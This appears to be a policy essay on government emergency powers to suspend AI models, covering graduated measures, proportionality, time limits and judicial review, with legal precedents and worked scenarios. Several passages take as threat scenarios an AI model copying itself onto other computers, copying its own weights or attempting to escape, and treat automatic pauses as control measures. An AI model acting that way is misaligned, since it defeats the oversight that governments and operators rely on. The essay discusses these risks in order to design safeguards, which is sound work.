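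A government can't weigh harm to foreign users if it doesn't know who they are, but developers and cloud companies usually know their large customers. They could keep a list of the hospitals, emergency services and payment systems that use each model, much as electricity companies keep lists of customers who rely on medical equipment at home. An official deciding whether to suspend a model could then exempt those customers or at least warn them. The list would never be complete, because some organizations would use the model through another company's product.

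### A ladder of measures

Governments could decide in advance on a ladder of measures, from mild to severe, and use the mildest one likely to contain the harm. For a commercial AI model, the ladder might look like this:

| Measure | Who keeps the service | What might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring, with the developer preserving its logs | Everyone | A weak suspicion |
| Limits on the number or speed of requests | Everyone, with delays | Harm that grows with use |
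| Return to the previous version | Everyone, without the newest features | Failures that began after an update |
| Suspension of autonomous functions | Everyone, with human approval of each action | Actions by the model that match the failures |
| Suspension in one sector or region | Everyone elsewhere | Harm concentrated in that sector or region |
| Suspension for all but essential users | Hospitals and emergency services | Strong evidence and severe harm |
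| Disconnection of the data centre | Nobody, including unrelated tenants | A model that its operator can't or won't stop |

Officials should not have to try every milder measure before using a stronger one. If a model is copying itself onto other computers, for example, limiting requests to it would waste time. Each measure should also expire automatically unless officials justify renewing it with fresh reasons.

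A mild measure can also test whether the model is the cause. In the invented example, suppose officials suspend the autonomous functions for an hour. Payments have a 0.8 chance of recovering in that time if the model is the cause, and a 0.1 chance if it isn't. If they recover, the probability that the model is responsible rises from 0.2 to two thirds (0.16 ÷ 0.24), which is high enough to justify full suspension in the 50-unit case. If they don't, the probability falls to about 5 per cent, and in the 10-unit case officials should lift the restriction and look for another cause.

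A graduated response is possible only if somebody has built the milder measures beforehand. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its models for everyone because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality. A government with only one available measure can always say that using it was necessary, as India did in Kashmir. Regulators should therefore require developers to build and test separate controls for autonomous functions, regions and types of customer before an emergency.

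### Catastrophic risk

Some people will object that officials cannot be expected to assess proportionality when an AI system might kill millions of people. Officials may have only minutes to act, and nobody can estimate the probability of something that has never happened. By the time they have compared seven measures, it may be too late for any of them to work.

Governments can apply the test quickly. The EU banned RT France within a week of the invasion, and the court accepted that the urgency excused the EU from hearing the company first. Under the Indian rules that the Supreme Court examined, an authorised official can suspend a network without prior approval when there is no alternative, but the order lapses unless a more senior official confirms it within 24 hours. The official must still give reasons, but a paragraph would often be enough to record the danger, the evidence and why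 a milder measure would fail.

When even that is too slow, governments and companies can weigh the costs and benefits in advance. American stock exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls 7 per cent before mid-afternoon, so nobody has to make that judgement while prices are collapsing. An AI developer could similarly set a model to pause if it tries to copy its own weights, after regulators have agreed the danger justifies an occasional false alarm.

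Severe measures can be the better choice even when the harm is uncertain. If the harm in the invented example were 10,000 units, full suspension would be better than the narrower measure whenever the probability of harm exceeded about 1 in 600. Its advantage could be greater if one surviving copy of a dangerous model could restart the harm, because removing 80 per cent of the copies might then achieve almost nothing. In that case, full suspension would be necessary even on a strict reading of the test.

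If a large enough harm can justify acting on a tiny probability, a government can justify almost anything by imagining a large enough harm. The suitability step prevents some of this abuse by ruling out measures that wouldn't work. For example, cutting off a country's internet will not stop a model running on servers abroad, however dangerous the model is. Officials should also have to point to specific evidence, such as logs that show an attempt to escape, before they rely on a probability they can't measure.

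Short time limits also let a government act on limited evidence for a few hours while it looks for better evidence. If full suspension does 3 units of harm over ten days and the harm builds up evenly, the first six hours do only 0.075 units. Harm doesn't always build up evenly, though. A hospital that relies on the model to decide which patients to treat first may suffer most in the first hour, before its staff have switched to another method.

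The objection is strongest when officials can neither estimate the danger nor learn more before they must decide. They have no formula to follow in that situation, and they may reasonably suspend a model that turns out to be harmless. They should still have to record what they knew and lift the suspension once the evidence no longer supports it.

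## Review of emergency powers

Review means that someone who did not make an emergency decision examines it and can end it, change it or provide a remedy. Officials who suspend a service on little evidence will sometimes be wrong, and they will find it hard to admit this because they have already told the public that the service was dangerous.

A system of review can be described by who examines the decision, when, on what evidence, and with what power to change the outcome. A weakness in one of these can make the review ineffective even if the others are sound. For example, Congress is independent of the US president, but its vote for a war powers resolution on Iran in June 2026 changed nothing. The Senate passed the resolution 50 to 48 after the House had passed it. *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (ABC News, 2026) describes the measure as symbolic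 and reports that the White House said it had "no significance".

### From prior approval to inquiry

A judge or committee can review a measure before it takes effect, as when police need a warrant to search a house. Prior approval can prevent harm that later review could only stop once it had begun. But the judge usually hears only the government's side, and approval takes time. American surveillance law therefore has an exception for urgent cases. The attorney general can authorise a foreign intelligence wiretap without waiting for a court, but must apply to one within seven days.

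In 2004, the Conservative MP Patrick Mercer proposed that a joint committee of privy counsellors, senior politicians who can receive secret briefings, should examine Britain's emergency regulations before the rest of Parliament did (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 26*, 2004). The final act contains no such committee. The idea would suit AI emergencies, because ministers could show a dozen people evidence that they would not show to all 650 MPs.

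Under a confirmation rule, the government acts first, but its order lapses unless someone approves it soon afterwards. India gives a senior official 24 hours to confirm a network suspension, but that official works for the same government. A judge or legislature is more independent, though usually slower.

An expiry date forces the government to justify a measure again if another body must approve the renewal. A court can review the measure at almost any time, hear both sides and award compensation, but only if someone has the money and the legal right to sue.

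An inquiry held after an emergency can draw on the most evidence, but it can do the least to help the people affected. Canada's Emergencies Act requires one. The government first used the act in February 2022, to clear protesters' lorries from Ottawa, and banks froze about 280 accounts. The government ended the emergency after nine days. A year later a commission led by the judge Paul Rouleau concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold. In January 2024, long after the banks had unfrozen the accounts, the Federal Court decided that it had not.

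### Time limits in Britain and the United States

Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers must put emergency regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is away, it must return within five days. Approved regulations still lapse after 30 days, and the two Houses can amend them or end them early.

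Ministers can replace lapsed regulations with new ones any number of times. An amendment in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004) would have ended any series of regulations after 90 days, but the act has no such cap.

American presidents have much more time. The US Constitution has no provision for emergency rule, as Good Authority's *How Congress is pushing back against Trump's unprecedented use of emergency powers* points out, so presidents rely mostly on statutes. In the early 1970s a Senate committee began studying the emergency Harry Truman had declared in 1950, the only one it knew to be in force. It found three more, including one over a postal strike, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025).

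The US Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to prevent emergencies from continuing indefinitely. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Each house of Congress would meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it, and simple majorities in both could end it without the president's agreement.

| | UK Civil Contingencies Act | US National Emergencies Act |
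|---|---|---|
| First vote | Both Houses, within seven days of receiving the regulations | None required |
| Expiry | 30 days | One year |
| Renewal | Ministers make new regulations, which Parliament must approve | The president signs a notice |
| Early end by legislators | Majorities in both Houses | A law the president signs, or two thirds of each house |
| Limit on renewals | None | None |

The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* explains how the American safeguards have all failed. Presidents renew emergencies with a signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a resolution that never goes to the president for signature or veto. The decision invalidated hundreds of similar checks, according to Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026). Congress can now end an emergency against the president's wishes only by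 overriding a veto, so 34 of the 100 senators are enough to keep one going indefinitely.

The third safeguard failed because Congress ignored it. The U.S. Code still says that each house "shall meet to consider a vote" every six months. The Congressional Research Service found that a Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, but it found no public record of Congress or its committees discussing the end of any emergency for the next quarter of a century. By February 2025 members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, but only one had become law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, about a month before Joe Biden had planned to end it.

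US presidents had made 91 declarations under the National Emergencies Act by February 2026, and more than half were still in effect (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The oldest, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, was renewed in November 2025 (Brennan Center, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, 2026).

Many old emergencies support sanctions that Congress would probably approve, so an emergency's age does not always indicate abuse. The Brennan Center found "remarkably few abuses" despite the missing checks, but presidents have since become less restrained. In *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, published in Notice & Comment, Berkeley law professor Elena Chachko counts 54 active emergencies, up from 30 in 2013. Sixteen declarations in the past fifteen years concerned domestic or partly domestic matters, such as immigration and supply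 chains. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) criticizes presidents for often trying to turn these powers into blank cheques.

The best-known reform would make emergencies end, rather than continue, when Congress does nothing. Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*, describes a 2019 bill called the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A June 2026 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), would also require Congress to pass a law approving each renewal. A president would then need majorities in both houses to continue an emergency, instead of a third of one house.

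Britain already has that default, but nobody has tested it, because ministers relied on other laws even during the pandemic. A parliamentary committee complained that most of the new rules were secondary legislation, often made without Parliament's prior approval. Its report, published by the UK Parliament, said that the legislature's emergency powers are "lent, not granted". A strict time limit in one statute can lead ministers to use another. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* has asked for views before a review of the act in 2027. That review would be a good occasion to apply the same limits to every statute that ministers might use in an AI emergency.

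### American courts and economic emergencies

On 6 August 2020 President Donald Trump, citing national security, ordered restrictions on two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Judges blocked both restrictions with preliminary injunctions, which stop a measure while the case continues. To get one, a claimant must show that it will probably win and will otherwise suffer harm that no later judgment could repair. The judge also weighs the harm to the other side and the public interest.

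WeChat's 19 million American users stood to lose the app at midnight on Sunday 20 September 2020. Judge Laurel Beeler issued an injunction against the ban that morning, according to GBH's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Administration's U.S. WeChat Ban* (2020). Users had sued, and she ruled for them on free speech grounds. She accepted that the government had a serious security interest but saw "scant little evidence" that a complete ban would serve it. Goldman's *WeChat Executive Order Enjoined Because (Of Course) It's Unconstitutional* quotes her suggestion of a milder measure, keeping the app off government devices, as Australia had done.

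TikTok sued on 18 September, and Judge Carl Nichols blocked the ban on new downloads nine days later, hours before it was due to start. At the request of TikTok users, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania then blocked all the restrictions, including those that would have cut off hosting and other services. On 7 December, *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, extended Nichols's injunction to the restrictions it had not yet covered.

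Both judges in the TikTok cases relied mainly on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which bars indirect as well as direct regulation. ASIL's *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* explains that Judge Beetlestone looked at the effect of the restrictions, while Judge Nichols looked at what the government intended. The difference would matter for an order to cut off a chatbot's computing power, which would stop its answers even if officials intended only to stop it from hacking.

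These judges could act in time because the government announced its restrictions weeks before they took effect. By contrast, the June 2026 order against Anthropic gave the company about 90 minutes' notice.

The tariff case took far longer. In February and April 2025 Trump used IEEPA to announce tariffs on imports from nearly every country, declaring emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion, and Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

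In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the six justices in the U.S. Supreme Court's majority disagreed about how suspicious judges should be of emergency powers. Chief Justice John Roberts, in a part of the opinion that only two colleagues joined, said the president needed clear permission from Congress for a step of such economic and political importance. He rejected the government's request for an exception for emergency statutes, quoting a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

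Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but suspended their decisions during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2026). The tariffs therefore stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled, more than a year after the first announcement. Importers can get refunds, which Chachko reports are officially estimated at $166 billion, but a later ruling could not make up the lost time for a patient whose hospital went without a diagnostic model for a year.

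The House had also voted on 11 February 2026 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canadian goods (*H. J. Res. 72*, 2026). A president who wanted to keep the tariffs could have vetoed the resolution, but not the court's ruling nine days later.

In each of these cases, the judges asked what the law allowed the president to do, and did not reject his claim that an emergency existed. Chachko proposes that when a president uses a broad emergency statute in a new way, and a narrower law normally governs the subject, judges should also presume that the emergency statute doesn't override the narrower law. Under that presumption, a detailed American law on suspending AI models would both give officials a power and make it harder for them to avoid its limits by invoking an older emergency statute.

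### Whether emergencies need more law or less

Legal scholars disagree about whether review during an emergency is worthwhile. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of September 2001, Bruce Ackerman proposed letting the executive act alone only until the legislature could meet, which he thought should take about a week. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. Extending it for another two months would require 60 per cent of the votes, the next two months 70 per cent, and any later renewal 80 per cent.

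In the US House of Representatives, which has 435 members, the votes needed to extend an emergency would rise from 218 to 261, then 305, then 348. After six months, any 88 members could end an emergency by withholding their votes. At present, it takes 290 to end one over a president's veto. The 88 members might end a power that people still needed, or trade their votes for something unrelated. That risk seems acceptable after six months, when Congress has had time to pass an ordinary law.

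Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject this approach. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they argue that governments have to trade some liberty for security in an emergency, and that the executive does this better than judges or legislators. Judges, they say, know less, act more slowly and are also affected by fear, so a court that second-guesses the government will correct some mistakes and cause others. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does.

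This argument is strong for the first hours of an AI emergency, when no judge could learn the facts in time, but it weakens quickly. A federal judge was able to understand the TikTok order and find its legal flaw within nine days. The political check also leaves out most of the people an AI order could affect, since users in Ghana, for example, cannot vote against an American president.

Oren Gross agrees that law sometimes cannot cope with an emergency, but fears that stretching it to fit will loosen it permanently. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argues that officials who see no lawful way to prevent a catastrophe may break the law if they say so openly and accept the consequences. The public then decides whether to approve what they did. For example, legislators might pass an act of indemnity, or a prosecutor might bring charges.

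Gross's proposal is honest, and the risk of prison should deter officials from acting casually. But it suits soldiers and police, who can break the law without anyone's cooperation, better than ministers dealing with data centres. A minister who wants a model switched off usually needs a company's engineers to do it, and the company's lawyers will ask for a valid order. The people who approve the act afterwards may also not be the people it harmed.

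David Dyzenhaus argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that officials never need to leave the law, because legislatures and judges can design institutions that work in an emergency. For instance, a court can use special procedures for secret evidence and still decide for itself whether the government is right. Dyzenhaus warns against "grey holes", in which the law constrains officials so little that they can do as they please while appearing to obey it. He considers grey holes worse than an open absence of law. The six-monthly reviews that Congress neglected for decades are a good example of a grey hole. Vermeule replies that grey holes are unavoidable, since no legislature can foresee every emergency and judges will always defer when they are frightened.

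The dispute is largely about timing and preparation. Posner and Vermeule are right that a judge who first hears of a model during an emergency should hesitate to overrule the engineers. But as Dyzenhaus rightly argues, governments can choose a judge, train a few technical advisers and write the forms well in advance. If they do, the period in which nobody outside the executive can usefully check a decision may shrink from weeks to about a day.

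### What makes AI decisions hard to review

In most national security cases, the government has secret information that the other side lacks. In an AI emergency, the company may know more than either the government or the judge, because it has the logs. A developer whose model is under suspicion will want to show that it was harmless, and may delete or overlook evidence that suggests otherwise. A court needs the original logs and an adviser who can read them, because a summary from the company or a ministry would give only its author's opinion of what the logs show.

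Some secrets are dangerous to reveal, such as a working method of getting past a model's safeguards. Britain has used special advocates since the 1990s to test secret evidence in deportation cases. These lawyers see the secret material and argue for the person it concerns, but after seeing it they generally can't discuss the case with that person. A special advocate would help customers challenge a suspension. The developer often won't need one, since telling a company how somebody attacked its own model reveals little.

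Some emergency measures, such as an automatic pause, must take effect within seconds, which is too fast for a judge to examine each decision beforehand. A judge can instead examine the rule that triggers the measure. If a rule pauses a model whenever it tries to copy its own weights, reviewers can check before an emergency how often the rule is triggered by mistake, and afterwards whether it worked as the company promised.

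Some emergency measures can't be undone. Regulations under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* may order the destruction of property, with or without compensation, and anything done under them remains valid after they lapse. Ministers could in theory have a developer's only copy of a model destroyed before Parliament voted on the regulations. An official should need a judge's approval before ordering the permanent deletion of an original, and should normally seal it instead. This rule need not cover copies on a thief's servers, because deleting them doesn't deprive the owner of the model.

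Foreign users are the hardest to protect. Chachko notes that foreigners with few ties to the United States have fewer legal arguments there than American companies do. An American developer might sue and win back access for everyone, or it might settle on terms that restore access only for Americans.

The Data Protection Review Court, which the United States created in 2022 to satisfy European judges who objected to American surveillance, is a useful precedent. People in approved countries complain through an authority at home, which passes the complaint to American officials. They can appeal the officials' decision to the court, where a special advocate helps the judges consider the case. The court can order a remedy, but it never tells complainants whether they were spied on. Governments could set up a similar process for people and organizations that lose AI services under an emergency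 order. It could give them fuller answers, because a hospital whose model has been shut off already knows that it was affected.

Review usually protects people against a government that has done too much, but a country can also suffer because a foreign government refuses to act. If a model in Virginia were disrupting Kenya's power supply and American officials left it running, Kenya would have no order to challenge. States could agree to give written reasons for such a refusal within 24 hours, the same deadline governments have for answering the World Health Organization's questions about an outbreak.

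### A review procedure

No country has a complete procedure for reviewing emergency measures against AI, but most of the elements of one can be found in the precedents. In the procedure described below, the state that can enforce a measure also reviews it, and a small UN desk keeps a public register of the orders. The desk notifies other governments of orders and passes on their complaints, but it cannot end an order.

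| Time | What happens | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Before an emergency | The legislature approves possible measures and automatic triggers; judges and technical advisers rehearse | Officials have only their ordinary powers |
| Hour 0 | A named official signs an order with an end date and a paragraph of reasons; the developer must preserve its logs | The company need not obey |
| Hour 6 | The UN desk receives the order and warns every country's contact point | The judge takes the omission into account |
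| Hour 24 | A duty judge with a technical adviser confirms, narrows or ends the measure | The order lapses |
| Day 3 | The government publishes its reasons; a special advocate sees any secret part | The court ignores the secret evidence |
| Day 7 | The legislature votes | The order lapses |
| Day 14 | The court hears the developer, its customers and foreign governments | The order lapses unless the judge explains the delay |
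| Day 30 | The order expires; a new one needs fresh evidence and a majority vote | The service returns |
| Days 60, 90 and 120 | Renewals need 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the votes | The service returns |
| Day 180 | The emergency measure ends for good | Only an ordinary law can continue it |
| Within two months of the end | An independent inquiry opens, and reports within a year | The court can order one |

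At hour 24, the duty judge checks only that a law allows the order, that the reasons refer to actual evidence, and that officials considered a milder measure. If a technical question is close, the judge should usually leave the measure in place until the hearing on day 14, when both sides have had time to read the logs.

The thresholds for renewal rise twice as fast as Ackerman's because a developer can often repair a model faster than a government can defeat a terrorist group. Anthropic had a new filter ready within 18 days of the June order. If a danger lasts six months, legislators have had time to write a proper law. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* recommends that laws passed after a crisis begins expire after four to five years. For AI, one or two years would be wiser, since the models that worried the legislators may be obsolete by then.

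An automatic lapse can be dangerous too, because a harmful model could come back online if a blackout kept the legislature from meeting to vote. When legislators physically cannot meet, the duty judge should be able to extend an order by 48 hours at a time. Many governments would also object to sending an order to a UN register within six hours, but the register needs only the name of the service, the end date and the general reason, most of which customers would soon discover themselves.

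If the Security Council ordered an emergency measure, national judges could still review how their own governments carried it out. The Council would need an office like its sanctions Ombudsperson to review the order itself.

### A false alarm

In the hypothetical payment failure discussed under proportionality, officials thought there was a 20 per cent chance that an AI model had caused it. Suppose they suspend the model completely at 9 a.m. on Monday, at a cost of $3 million a day, but the real cause is a broken router.

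At ten o'clock payments are still failing. If the suspension had a 95 per cent chance of restoring them when the model was the cause, and they had a 10 per cent chance of recovering on their own when it was not, the probability that the model is responsible has fallen to about 1.4 per cent. Officials should lift the order at once. If they are too embarrassed to do so, the duty judge will ask about it by Tuesday morning. The mistake would then cost about $3 million, compared with $90 million if the order had run for 30 days without review.

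The error would be harder to detect if the router happened to recover just after the suspension. The estimated probability that the model was at fault would then rise to about 70 per cent, and the duty judge would probably confirm the order, with everyone having acted reasonably. The technical adviser might not discover the error until the hearing on day 14, when comparing the logs with the times of the failures. By then the suspension would have cost $42 million. An earlier hearing would be cheaper, but the adviser might not have finished reading the logs.

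The inquiry should blame officials who ignored evidence but not those who were simply wrong, because a minister who expects to lose office over every false alarm will wait too long to act in the next emergency.

### A pretext

Suppose a government expects to lose an election on Sunday. On Friday at six in the evening, it suspends a popular messaging service, falsely claiming that AI agents have taken over thousands of accounts and are spreading panic.

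If the duty judge is independent, the service is back by Saturday evening because the technical adviser finds no such accounts in the logs, but the opposition has still lost a day of campaigning. If the government controls the judge, the order stays in force until the legislature votes the following Friday, five days after the election. Time limits measured in days therefore do little to restrain a government that needs the order to last only a weekend.

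Legislators can deal with this case with a separate rule for communications. During the month before an election, an order against a messaging or news service should need a judge's approval before it takes effect. This would occasionally delay a justified measure by a few hours. Meanwhile, officials could act against any hijacked accounts and leave the service running.

A government could also avoid the deadline by replacing each order before it got there. The rules should therefore count all orders about the same danger as one. The 90-day cap that Britain left out in 2004 would have worked this way. A minister might also avoid signing an order by telephoning the company and hinting that its licence is at risk. Companies should have to register such requests as if they were orders, although a company that fears for its licence may not do so.

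None of this will stop a government that controls the courts and more than 80 per cent of the legislature. The UN register would at least show that the order cited no evidence, and other governments could then refuse to help enforce it. If the company has its servers abroad, it could also refuse to suspend the service. Its local employees would bear most of the risk, because the government can arrest them.
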